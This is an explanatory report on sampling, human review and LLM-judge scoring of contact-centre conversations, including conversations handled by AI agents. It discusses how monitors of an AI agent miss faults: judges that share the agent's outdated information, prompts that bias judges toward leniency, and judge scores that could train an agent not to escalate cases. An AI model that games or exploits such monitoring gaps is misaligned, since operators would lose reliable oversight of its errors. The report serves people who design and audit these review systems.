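Manufacturers faced a similar problem long before contact centres did. In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed acceptance sampling methods for deciding whether to accept a batch of parts, called a lot, without testing every one. An inspector tests n parts and accepts the lot if at most c are defective. Otherwise, the factory inspects the entire lot and replaces the defective parts.

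One of their methods fixes the risk of accepting a lot whose defect rate is at the limit of what the buyer will tolerate, usually at 10%. It then chooses n and c to minimise the total amount of inspection, including the full inspection of rejected lots. The smallest sample is often not the cheapest. Take a week's 25,000 conversations, and suppose the firm will tolerate a fault rate of 1% but the usual rate is 0.1%. These two plans give about the same protection against a bad week:

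| Plan | Chance of accepting a week with 1% faults | Chance of accepting a normal week | Average reviews in a normal week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 230, accept only if there are no faults | 10% | 79% | 5,300 |
| Read 532, accept if there are at most two faults | 10% | 98% | 950 |

The stricter-looking plan rejects a fifth of normal weeks, and each rejection means reading about 25,000 conversations. Allowing two faults requires a sample more than twice as large but saves over 80% of the work. A firm that treats every fault in a sample as an emergency may therefore be wasting much of its review budget.

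The method assumes that each lot comes from one process working under the same conditions, so that the inspected parts are a fair guide to the others. It also assumes that the factory can hold the lot back until the inspector has decided. Customer conversations don't meet the second condition, because the AI agent's answers reach customers before anyone reviews them.

The fault rate is also unlikely to stay constant. A new model, a changed instruction or an edited help page starts a new lot, and clean reviews from before the change are weak evidence of the fault rate afterwards. Even if the firm changes nothing, a postal strike can bring in many unfamiliar questions overnight.

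Acceptance sampling fits actions that a firm can delay. If the AI agent approves refunds during the week and the bank sends them on Friday, the pending refunds form a lot. Reviewers can check a sample on Thursday and stop the whole lot if too many of the sampled refunds are wrong.

### How often a fault happens before anyone catches it

Once conversations are live, the firm also needs to know how many customers a fault will affect before anyone notices. Let s be the share of conversations that the firm reviews, and q the probability that a reviewer who reads a faulty conversation spots the fault. Each instance of the fault then has a probability sq of being caught. The chance that the first k instances all escape is (1 − sq)ᵏ, and on average the first one caught is number

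1/(sq)

If the firm reviews a random 2% of cases (s = 2%) and reviewers spot every fault they read (q = 1), a fault will have happened 50 times on average by the time it is first caught. To be 95% confident of catching it, the firm must allow for about 3/(sq) instances, or 148 by the exact calculation. If reviewers spot only 70% of the faults they read, the average rises to 71.

The frequency of the fault doesn't appear in this formula. A rare fault affects as many customers before its discovery as a common one, but it takes longer to do so. With 100,000 conversations a month, the times are as follows:

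| Fault affects one conversation in | Instances a month | Time until 50 instances | Time until 148 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.5 days | 4.4 days |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5 months | 15 months |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 42 years | 123 years |

Whether 50 instances are acceptable depends on the loss from each. Fifty mistakes over £5 vouchers cost £250, while fifty over £500 laptops cost £25,000. To limit the average to five instances, the firm would have to review 20% of conversations, ten times its present budget. Random review is unsuitable for a fault that must not happen even once, because it has only a 2% chance of catching the first instance, and only after it has happened.

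AI agents have one advantage, which is that their errors are easier to trace than a representative's occasional lapse. An agent often gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question, so once a reviewer finds one instance, the firm can search its records for the others and contact those customers.

### What a review backlog costs

The calculation assumes that reviewers read each selected conversation immediately. If reviews take d days and the fault occurs r times a day, it will happen about r × d more times before the firm can act, for a total of

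1/(sq) + r × d

In MaxContact's survey, representatives received feedback on a call after 3.08 days on average. If correcting an AI agent took as long, a fault that occurs in one of every 100 conversations would occur about 100 more times before it was corrected, on top of the first 50. A fault in one of every 10,000 would occur about once more. Faster reviews therefore help mainly with common faults, while rare ones require a larger sample.

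A backlog that keeps growing is much worse. Suppose the firm selects 2,000 conversations a month but its reviewers finish only 1,500. After six months, 3,000 are waiting, which is two months' work. If the reviewers read the oldest first, a new fault that affects one conversation in 100 will occur about 2,000 more times while the first selected example waits for review. The firm would do far better to discard 500 selected conversations at random each month and review the rest on time. Its sampling rate would fall from 2% to 1.5%, which would raise the average number of instances before discovery only from 50 to 67.

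Reviewers who fall behind rarely discard cases at random. The US Postal Service required each quality analyst to complete at least 15 evaluations a day. *Customer Care Centers* (USPS Office of Inspector General, 2015) reports that analysts missed 75% of the required reviews in the 2014 financial year. The review system was down for only 14% of operating hours, so the faults that managers blamed cannot explain most of the shortfall. Analysts said training duties and standing in for supervisors took up their time. They had about 20 minutes for each review, including listening to a call that lasted nearly seven minutes on average, and they saved time by choosing shorter calls.

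### When the sample is not random

Choosing short calls harmed the estimate more than missing reviews did. If the analysts had completed a random quarter of their reviews, the Postal Service would have had a less precise but still unbiased estimate. Instead, the auditors concluded that the results could not represent the calls as a whole. Reviewers judged that staff gave complete and accurate information in 54% of the calls they checked between April and September 2014. Long calls probably involve harder questions, so the figure for all calls may have been lower.

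A larger sample does not correct this kind of bias. Suppose 70% of a firm's chats are short, with a fault rate of 3%, and 30% are long, with a fault rate of 15%. The overall rate is 6.6%. If reviewers read 2,000 chats, all of them short, they will estimate a rate of about 3% with a margin of error of less than one percentage point, and the true rate will be well outside that margin. They will also never detect a fault that occurs only in long chats, because s is zero for those chats.

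Biased selection is common. In COPC's late 2021 survey of more than 900 executives, 63% said their organisations select contacts for review randomly, and 25% said the assessor chooses. COPC's standard requires an unbiased method. An assessor who picks the calls may favour short ones, interesting ones or those of a representative already under suspicion. Supervisors have good reasons to pick particular calls for coaching, and choosing cases by risk can find more faults than random selection. But the fault rate in those cases does not indicate the overall rate. A firm that uses both random and targeted selection needs to keep the two sets of results separate.

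The IRS learned much of this over several decades. At first, managers sat beside their own staff to listen to calls, so representatives knew when they were being monitored and could take more care than usual. The IRS then let managers listen remotely, which solved that problem, but the accuracy scores they gave were still very high and did not match those of the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. Rosage takes this mismatch as a sign that the managers were not impartial. In 1988 the IRS added a central team that phoned in with invented tax questions, but representatives learned to recognise the callers. The IRS did not set up a central site to sample real calls until 1997.

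Even then, some calls could not enter the sample. Lines were open until 2 a.m., but reviewers stopped at midnight. This gap was small, but Select Statistics' *Using Statistical Sampling for Monitoring Call Centre Quality* warns of a larger one, in which a firm samples only office hours and misses customers with different needs. Transfers were a more serious problem for the IRS, because reviewers could not follow a call that moved to another site. Those callers had reached somebody who couldn't help them, so their calls were probably more likely than average to go wrong. Rosage expected call recording to solve both problems.

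Dropping calls after they have been sampled can matter as much. In 2005 the IRS monitored 35,336 account calls but judged the accuracy of only 32,527, leaving out 8%. Some of the omitted calls may have contained no answer to judge. But if they all did, and 80% of those answers were accurate, including them would have lowered the published accuracy rate of 91.5% by 0.9 points, three times the sampling margin.

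Software that reviews every eligible conversation can have the same bias if the firm limits which conversations are eligible. MaxContact's automated review lets firms set a minimum call length and include only calls with successful outcomes. A firm that applied similar filters to its AI agent's chats would leave out customers who gave up after two messages, but could still report complete coverage.

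## How human reviewers score, and how often they are wrong

A random sample gives an accurate fault rate only if reviewers recognise the faults in it. They miss some, and they also mark some good conversations as faulty. When faults are rare, these false alarms can easily outnumber the real faults.

### One review, from recording to appeal

Louisiana Healthcare Connections' *Member & Provider Call Audit and Quality Criteria and Protocol* (2021) sets out how the American health plan reviews calls. The reviewer listens to a call and fills in a scorecard with two parts. The compliance part has seven items, each worth a set number of points, and the pass mark is 90%. If checking the caller's identity were worth 20 points out of 100, missing it alone would fail the call, but missing a 5-point item would not. The service part carries no points. The reviewer marks the greeting, communication skills,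 "complete and correct resolution" and closing as pass or fail, and a representative who passes three of the four meets expectations.

Any one of three faults reduces a review's whole score to zero: improperly releasing health information, mishandling an emergency, or contributing to a problem with access to care. An established representative has five reviews a month and needs an average of 90%. One zero limits that average to 80%, so the representative misses the target for that month even if the reviewer was mistaken.

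A representative who disagrees with a score sends evidence to a team leader, who listens to the call. If the leader sides with the reviewer, the representative gets coaching and the appeal ends. Otherwise a second reviewer rescores the call, and the leader can take a further dispute to the quality manager or a director. Two failed months out of three lead to counselling, and five out of six lead to a review for dismissal.

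Appeals correct only undeserved failing scores, because nobody contests an undeserved pass. An AI agent does not appeal its scores, so a firm that reviews one needs a second person to check the failures. Otherwise, the firm may change an instruction that was right.

### Calibration sessions

Reviewers also need to apply the same standard. Firms try to do this with calibration sessions, in which reviewers score the same conversation and reconcile their differences. *Inter-Rater Reliability Training Exercises for CATI Supervisors* (Klein, 2007) describes such sessions at a university survey centre in Wisconsin, where 15 raters monitored telephone interviewers. The raters played a recording together, scored it independently and then discussed each category. Scoring before the discussion matters because people may otherwise adopt the view of whoever speaks first.

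According to Klein, some people stay quiet in these large-group sessions, and a single exercise takes several hours. Raters who worked in pairs heard a wider range of interviews, but the two could agree with each other and still differ from everyone else. The centre therefore added a test before and after each round of training, in which all raters scored the same interview without discussing it. Klein reports that staff found this useful, but gives no figures on whether agreement improved.

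Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong. If the supervisor leading the session has misread the refund policy, everyone may leave with the same misreading.

### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious way to measure agreement is to count how often two reviewers give the same verdict. This is misleading when nearly every call passes. In the following example, two reviewers score the same 100 calls and each fails five:

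| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 91 | 4 |
| First reviewer fails | 4 | 1 |

They agree on 92 calls, which sounds excellent. But if each had failed five calls at random, they would have agreed on about 90.5% of them, because both would pass a call 0.95 × 0.95 of the time and both would fail it 0.05 × 0.05 of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If a is the observed agreement and e the agreement expected by chance, then

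κ = (a − e)/(1 − e) = (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These reviewers' agreement is barely above chance. Of the nine calls that at least one reviewer failed, both failed only one.

When faults are rare, a few calls can change kappa a lot. If the reviewers had agreed on three failures instead of one, kappa would have been 0.58. Other measures of agreement can give very different results on the same data. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three people labelled test questions for language models, and any two of them agreed 89% of the time on average. A version of kappa for several raters was only 0.25, while Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rare categories, was 0.88. For the two call reviewers above, AC1 would be 0.91 because they agree that most calls are fine, but a firm that wants to find faults needs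 them to agree on which calls are faulty.

### What call reviewers agree on

Few studies of agreement among working call reviewers are public. The most useful is *Summarizing Behaviour* (Danieli, Balamurali and colleagues, 2016), in which eight quality supervisors from a large European call centre company scored real calls. Three scored 288 calls to the Paris transport authority, and five scored 300 calls to an Italian computer help desk. They marked each item pass, fail or not applicable. The Italian figures here come from the second of two batches, which the supervisors scored under stricter conditions.

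| Scorecard item | Kappa, French calls | Kappa, Italian calls |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the opening procedure | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Follows the closing script | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Is polite and proactive | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Gives reasons when asking the customer to wait | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Gives information clearly and concisely | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Listens actively and asks relevant questions | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Uses positive words | −0.13 | 0.15 |

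The supervisors mostly agreed on whether a representative had followed a script, but hardly at all on whether they had listened. Rare failures explain some of the low agreement figures, but not the figure for positive words in the French calls. That item had 154 passes, 67 failures and 67 "not applicable" by majority vote, and agreement was still worse than chance. Some of the high figures are also less impressive than they look. No Italian call failed the closing script by majority vote, so the 0.94 mainly reflects agreement on when the item applied.

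*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, lists three possible causes of low agreement: vague instructions, too little training and a subjective task. Danieli and colleagues found signs of vague instructions, because agreement was poor on items that combined several questions. They suggest splitting "listens actively and asks relevant questions" into two items. Carelessness seems a less likely cause, because two of the reviewers were very consistent when they rescored 60 calls without seeing their earlier marks. The correlation between their old and new scores was 0.93 within about 40 days and 0.80 after a longer gap. The reviewers apparently had stable standards that differed from one another's, a problem that calibration sessions are meant to fix.

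Subjective items are common on real scorecards. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) uses 30 questions from contact centres' own forms, and staff who knew the customers classed 20 of them as subjective.

### How reviewer errors distort the fault rate

Even fairly good reviewers can produce a badly wrong estimate. Suppose 2% of conversations contain a fault, and reviewers catch 80% of the faults but wrongly fail 5% of the good conversations. The firm's 2,000 monthly reviews would then come out like this:

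| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer fails it | 32 | 98 | 130 |
| Reviewer passes it | 8 | 1,862 | 1,870 |

The measured fault rate is 130/2,000, or 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. Three in four of the conversations the reviewer failed are sound. If two such reviewers made their mistakes independently, their kappa would be only 0.18, so reviewers who aren't unusually poor could produce the low kappa in the earlier example.

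These errors also hide improvement. If the firm halved the true rate to 1%, the measured rate would fall only from 6.5% to about 5.8%, and a manager might conclude that the work had achieved little.

A firm that knows its reviewers' error rates can undo the distortion. Let p be the true fault rate, q the share of faults that reviewers catch, f the share of good conversations that they wrongly fail, and m the measured rate. Then

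m = pq + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (m − f)/(q − f) = (0.065 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 2%

The correction depends heavily on f. If the firm assumed f was 4%, it would estimate a fault rate of 3.3%, but if it assumed 6%, it would estimate 0.7%. To measure f to within one percentage point, it would need reviewers' verdicts on about 1,800 conversations that it already knew to be sound. Dividing by 0.75 also widens the margin of sampling error on 2,000 reviews from 1.1 points to 1.4.

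It is often easier to have a more careful reviewer check all 130 failures. At 15 minutes each, this takes about 33 hours and identifies the 32 real faults, so the firm knows that at least 1.6% of its sample is faulty. The eight missed faults are much harder to find because they are spread among 1,870 passes. Rechecking 200 of those passes would find fewer than one missed fault on average.

### What managers think of their own reviews

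In ContactBabel's 2026 survey, 215 British managers rated how well their own review processes work, so the answers measure confidence more than accuracy. Enghouse Interactive, which sells call recording and automated quality software, sponsored the chapter reporting these results.

Respondents were most confident in using review to assess individuals. In the chart, 62% called review very effective for evaluating representatives' performance and training needs, and 55% for regulatory compliance. Only 38% called it very effective for using the findings to improve customer experience, and 18% for using them elsewhere in the organisation.

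The text gives 42% for customer experience instead of 38%. The two figures match if the text leaves out the 10% of respondents who don't use review for that purpose. The same explanation works for the figures by channel:

| Channel | Very effective, all respondents | Very effective, those who review the channel | Ineffective, those who review the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbound calls | 40% | 42% | 16% |
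| Outbound calls | 20% | 29% | 15% |
| Web chat | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| Email | 12% | 20% | 33% |
| Back-office work | 8% | 12% | 23% |
| Social media | 6% | 14% | 43% |

The first column comes from the chart, and the other two come from recalculating it without the firms that don't use or review the channel. The recalculated figures match every channel percentage in ContactBabel's text. By this calculation, a quarter of the firms that handle email do not review it.

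The text reports that 42% of managers had a major problem finding time to analyse and use their data, but the chart gives 40% for that and 42% for a lack of time or resources to coach and train. This looks like a slip, and the difference is too small to matter.

### What scores leave out, and what happens when they become targets

A high score may not mean the customer got help. On the health plan's scorecard, only the compliance items carry points, and a representative can fail "complete and correct resolution" and still meet expectations for service. The IRS's *Embedded Quality (EQ) Program for Accounts Management, Campus Collection, Campus Examination* (2023) avoids this by scoring whether the taxpayer got the right answer separately from legal requirements, internal procedure, professionalism and timeliness.

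Gartner found in 2024 that pursuing high scores for quality leads review teams to put too much weight on procedure and miss the causes of poor performance. Disagreement among reviewers probably adds to this. Reviewers agree most on whether staff followed the script, so a firm that wants a more reliable scorecard will be tempted to drop the items about listening and explaining. ContactBabel's surveys have consistently found that most customers value a solution at first contact above all, and following a greeting script does not give them one.

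Targets make the problem worse. Around 2009, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare in the United States, required at least 90% of monitored staff at older contractors, and 93% at newer ones, to meet expectations on customer skills and on knowledge. A contractor close to its target can train its staff better, but it can also mark more leniently or choose easier calls to review, as the Postal Service's analysts did to save time.

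A firm can also change what counts as a pass. The Louisiana plan's revision log shows a pass mark of 95% in 2011, 93% in 2015 and 95% again at the end of 2017, and the 2021 policy lowered it to 90%. The plan also made extreme rudeness an automatic fail in 2017 but had removed it from the list by 2019. Comparing pass rates across years would therefore be a poor way to judge whether service had improved.

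### Effects on the people under review

Closer monitoring seems to raise scores. Bhave (2014), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring and Employee Job Performance*, found that call centre workers scored higher on call quality when they were assessed more often. However, the scores come from the monitoring, so some of the gain may reflect workers learning what reviewers look for.

How much monitoring harms workers depends largely on how managers use the results. For *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being* (2021), O'Brady and Doellgast surveyed 1,894 unionised American call centre workers at six employers. Their findings suggest that effective unions reduce emotional exhaustion by making monitoring fairer and more focused on development. They also cite a 2002 study by Holman and colleagues, in which call centre workers had less depression, anxiety and exhaustion when managers used monitoring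 to develop staff rather than discipline them. In related survey work, Doellgast and O'Brady found that workers under more stress were absent more often and more likely to want to quit.

Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports that intense automated monitoring is closely associated with pressure to work at an unhealthy pace, anxiety and injuries. Surveys like these cannot show which came first, and badly run firms may simply monitor more. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (2026), Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe interviewed 34 call centre workers in Britain and Greece, who mostly blamed their problems on managers, company culture and business models more than on the technology. Many of the British interviewees were union members, which may have influenced what they emphasised.

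Reviewer error adds to the unfairness. If reviewers wrongly fail 5% of good calls, a representative who makes no mistakes still has about a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten reviews. This strain doesn't limit how closely a firm can review an AI agent, but it matters for the representatives who take over the agent's cases.

### Why reviewers miss rare faults

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and studies have found miss rates rising from 10% to between 30% and 40% when only the frequency of targets changed. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as finding weapons in X-rayed bags. People could distinguish rare targets from other objects about as well as common ones, but needed more evidence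 before reporting them. Experts and novices did not differ reliably. Smaller studies found larger effects, so the true effect may be weaker than the average.

Immediate feedback after every decision made people even more reluctant to report a target, presumably because it kept confirming that nothing was there. Contact centre reviewers get less feedback, and through appeals they learn only about good calls they wrongly failed, never about faults they missed. This may well make them more lenient.

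In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter review sessions might help more than stricter instructions.

Reading a conversation is different from searching an image, and reviewers may drift the other way on some scorecard items. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people broadened their idea of what belonged in it. A reviewer who rarely hears real rudeness might similarly start to fail calls that are merely brusque.

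In either case, q and f change with the fault rate, which undermines the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose an AI agent improves until only 1% of its conversations are faulty, and its reviewers now catch 65% of faults and wrongly fail 2% of good conversations. The measured rate would be 2.6%. A firm that still used the old values of 80% and 5% would calculate a fault rate of −3.2%. A firm therefore needs to measure q and f again whenever the fault rate changes much.

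Planting known faults among the real cases can help measure how often reviewers miss faults and help them miss fewer. Many countries require airports to do this with software that projects fictitious weapons into images of passengers' bags and tells the screener immediately afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who looked for a letter T among distorted Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, some or all of which contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the original 250, with no significant rise in false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the extra targets worked by making the T seem more common.

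The benefit was greatest for the type of target that the researchers planted most often. A contact centre that planted only wrong refund deadlines might therefore do little to help its reviewers notice a disclosed address. It would need to plant several kinds of fault, including rare and serious ones. It would also need to exclude the planted cases when it calculated the AI agent's fault rate. If one review in 20 were a planted case, these cases would take up 100 of the 2,000 monthly reviews, or about 25 hours of work.

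## Scoring every conversation by machine and choosing what people see

People at the example firm can read only 2,000 of its 100,000 monthly conversations, but an LLM judge can score all 100,000. Nearly half of the regulated British contact centres in MaxContact's survey already have AI review every call. When the judge scores every conversation, people mostly read the ones it selects, so its mistakes affect both the fault rate the firm reports and which faults anyone sees.

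### From recording to flag

The judge works from a transcript. A chat already has one, but a phone call has to go through speech recognition first. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar of the software vendor Observe.AI, in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, report a word error rate of 11.2% for the company's speech recognition. At that rate, a call of 2,000 words, roughly the average in their data, would contain over 200 errors. Most are probably harmless, but Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, found that recognition errors fell mainly on names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses, details a reviewer needs to check the facts.

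Observe.AI turns each scorecard item into a yes-or-no question with written sub-criteria. One question is whether the representative resolved the issue. The answer is yes if the representative gave a solution or a full explanation by the end of the call and the customer acknowledged it, for example with "okay" or "thanks". Another is whether the representative stated a caller's date of birth or other personal details before the caller had supplied them. A transcript that attributed one line to the wrong speaker could reverse that answer.

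The judge receives the transcript and a question. It is told to list the evidence for each sub-criterion, combine it into a rationale, and then give a confidence score from 0 to 100 and an answer. If the answer indicates a fault, software flags the conversation and a person checks the flag. The listed evidence makes the check quick when the fault is something the representative said. If the fault is an omission, such as a missing identity check, the person still has to read the whole conversation.

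### What full coverage leaves out

Scoring every conversation removes sampling error. This matters most for rare faults, such as disclosing an address to one customer in 10,000. A random 2% sample would first catch such a disclosure at the 50th instance on average, while a judge that scores every conversation and detects 70% of them would flag the first or second.

But a judge also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags only 0.5% of the other conversations, it would catch about seven of a month's ten disclosures and raise about 500 false flags. Checking every flag would take about 127 hours at 15 minutes each.

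The 70% figure also holds only if the judge misses faults at random. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the judge may catch every disclosure of one kind and none of another, and a fault of the second kind could continue indefinitely. The risk is greatest if the judge and the AI agent rely on the same information. If both use an out-of-date help page, the AI agent will give the wrong refund deadline and the judge will mark it correct.

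The judge answers only the questions on the scorecard. If none of them covers invented discounts, the firm can score every conversation without learning whether the AI agent invents them. A badly worded question can also hide a fault. Observe.AI's criteria count an issue as resolved when a customer hears a false refund deadline and replies "okay, thanks."

Some faults do not appear in the transcript. When Taobao's AI agent told a customer that a refund had gone through, only the payment record could show that part of the money was missing. Wang and colleagues also found that missing screenshots and messages biased their model's labels. In one example, a representative's reply was missing from the log, and the model marked the representative as showing no initiative, while a person marked the opposite.

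*HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with people, avoids some of this by using LLM judges only for questions that cannot be answered from system records. Ordinary software checks whether a task succeeded and whether the agent took a protected action safely. A contact centre could likewise check each promised refund against payment records and use an LLM judge to assess how the AI agent explained the refund.

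### Answers that change when the conversation doesn't

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested whether judges respond to things that should not affect a score. They took 3,000 real call transcripts from 12 industries and 30 questions from contact centres' own scorecards, with equal numbers of yes and no answers. They made several versions of each transcript that differed in one respect, such as the representative's name, and gave them to 18 language models. A second model checked that the changes had kept the meaning, and people audited the results.

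The main measure was how often two versions of the same call received different answers. The table gives averages across the 18 models.

| What differed between the versions | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same transcript again) | 3.8% |
| Name suggesting a different ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Name suggesting a different religion | 6.3% |
| Representative's gender | 6.8% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
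| Representative's past scores | 9.0% |
| Name and expressions suggesting a different religion | 9.2% |
| Customer's status, such as "VIP" | 9.6% |
| Name and expressions suggesting a different ethnicity | 9.7% |
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |

Names alone changed few answers beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency. Cultural cues in the representative's speech, such as "Inshallah", had a larger effect, and coaching notes had by far the largest. Replacing one coaching note with another would change about five answers on a 30-question scorecard for the same call. A representative whose notes mention a lack of empathy may therefore keep getting marked down for it after improving.

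These figures count changes in either direction, so they do not show that any group received lower marks. Some of the style changes may also have deserved a different answer. For example, one sub-criterion penalises representatives who sound "overly formal", and the researchers made some representatives more formal to test whether the answer changed.

Consistency varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 5.4% of its answers on average, compared with 1.3% when it scored an identical transcript again, while the small model Llama 3.2 3B changed 13.0%. Larger models were generally more consistent, but accuracy was a poor predictor of consistency. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels about equally often, at 79% and 81%, yet changed 10.9% and 6.3% of their answers. Newer models have replaced most of those in the study and may do better.

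Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also told eight of the models to ignore identity, background information and style. The share of changed answers fell by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points in seven models and rose slightly in the eighth. A simpler remedy for the largest effects is to leave the information out of the prompt. A judge does not need past scores, coaching notes or the customer's status to decide whether a representative checked an address.

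When the agent is an AI, the same weakness could mislead the people who maintain it. A judge that has read last month's list of the agent's faults may still report them after the firm has fixed them. The study did not vary customers' names or ways of speaking, so it does not show whether judges overlook more faults in conversations with some groups of customers.

### Where judges and people agree

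The most accurate model in the Observe.AI study, Amazon's Nova Premier, matched the human labels on 94% of answers, and the models averaged 82%. The test had equal numbers of yes and no answers, but where faults are rare, most flags from a judge with 94% accuracy could be false alarms.

Agreement also depends on the question. Singh and colleagues at Sprinklr, a customer service software company, had people, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 score 242 retail and telecom conversations with voice agents. Human scoring took 24 to 36 minutes per conversation. The table compares average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with GPT-4.1 first and GPT-5 second in the judge columns.

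| Measure | People, telecom | Judges, telecom | People, retail | Judges, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided unnecessary turns | 0.88 | 0.96, 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| Asked for needed confirmations | 1.00 | 0.93, 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.97, 0.99 |
| Got key details right | 0.84 | 0.48, 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38, 0.44 |
| Customer's experience | 0.22 | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.48, 0.45 |
| Safety of irreversible actions | 0.99 | 0.20, 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.51, 0.43 |

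The judges' scores were close to people's on the first two measures and about twice as generous on the customer's experience. The largest gap was on safety in telecom. Singh and colleagues attribute it partly to escalations, for example when a customer has a locked SIM card and the right action is to transfer the case to a person. The judges sometimes credited the AI agent for the transfer and sometimes penalised it for leaving the task unfinished. A firm that used such scores to improve its AI agent could unintentionally train it not to escalate.

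Even the close results are weaker than they look, because they compare averages. A judge and a person could give the same average score while disagreeing about which conversations were good.

Judges are sometimes unreliable on facts and sometimes reliable on feelings. The telecom judges differed greatly from people on whether the AI agent got key details right. NatWest's judge did poorly on empathy, but the model that scored Taobao's chats did well. In samples of 500, Wang and colleagues found that it agreed with people on 95% of empathy scores, with a kappa of 0.88, and on 87% of scores for the customer's mood, with a kappa of 0.82. The Taobao model scored empathy on a simple three-point scale. Singh and colleagues cite a study that divided empathic communication into 21 aspects and found that agreement between experts and models ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.17 to 0.86. A firm's definition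 of empathy may therefore matter as much as its decision to measure it.

Using several judges may not solve the problem, because they may share the same error and agree with each other without agreeing with people. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 gave nearly identical safety scores in telecom, and both were far from the human score. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside customer service. Judges and people agreed closely on factual questions, but on healthcare advice the judges tended to overlook whether the patient could afford the treatment or needed reassurance.

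The examples in a judge's prompt can also make it too lenient. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos, varying how many of the examples were acceptances. When most were, the judge's acceptance rate rose to 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus on one set of questions and 19.5 points above it on another. An equal excess of rejections had no such effect. Using equal numbers of acceptances and rejections removed the inflation, though the judge still made mistakes on individual answers. The experiment used only one judge, but a contact centre could easily give its judge too many passing examples, since most real conversations pass.

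### Correcting the judge with a human sample

A firm can correct the judge's overall fault rate without fixing the judge. Say it flags 6.0% of the month's 100,000 conversations. People also score 1,000 of these, chosen at random. Within this sample the judge flags 6.3% and people find faults in 2.5%, so the judge's rate is 3.8 percentage points too high. Subtracting that from the rate for all conversations gives

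6.0% − (6.3% − 2.5%) = 2.2%

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and machine learning researchers call it prediction-powered inference, the name under which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. The result is a little below the 2.5% that people found because the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of flagged conversations than the whole month did.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. Its precision depends on how often the judge and people disagree. Let d be the share of the m double-scored conversations on which they disagree, and b the judge's average error, here 3.8 points. When the judge has scored far more conversations than people have, the 95% margin of error is about

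1.96 × √((d − b²)/m)

If people and the judge flagged 20 of the same conversations, then the judge alone flagged 43 and people alone flagged 5, so d is 4.8% and the margin is 1.3 points. The table compares this method with three other ways to use the same data.

| Method | Estimated fault rate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human sample alone | 2.5% | 1.0 |
| Difference estimator | 2.2% | 1.3 |
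| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.1% | 1.7 |
| Difference estimator with a weight | 2.4% | 0.8 |

The simple correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. As a rough rule, it helps only if the judge and people disagree on fewer conversations than people find faulty. Here they disagree on 48, and people find 25 faulty. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses the judge's error rates, is even less precise. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, its margin is always wider than the difference estimator's.

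The last method, known as PPI++, gives the judge only as much influence as its accuracy deserves. With a weight w, the estimate is

2.5% + w × (6.0% − 6.3%)

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight here is about 0.31, which improves precision as much as about 300 extra human reviews, or 75 hours of work, would. The 1,000 human reviews still provide most of the information. When a fault is rare and the judge raises many false alarms, scoring every conversation is mainly useful for finding individual cases rather than measuring the rate.

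The correction works only if the firm chooses the double-scored conversations at random, whatever the judge decided. If it used only flagged ones, it would find the judge's false alarms but not the faults the judge missed. People should also score without seeing the judge's answer, since it could influence theirs. The judge, its prompt and the mix of conversations have to be the same in the sample as in the rest of the month. If the model were updated halfway through, the firm would need a new sample.

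The method also needs enough human scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 15, because with very few, the method can do worse than human scores alone. That minimum is far too low for rare faults, because at a fault rate of 2.5%, about two in three samples of 15 would contain no faults.

The correction also treats human verdicts as correct. If reviewers miss a fifth of faults and wrongly fail some good conversations, the corrected figure estimates what those reviewers would have found in all 100,000 conversations, including their mistakes.

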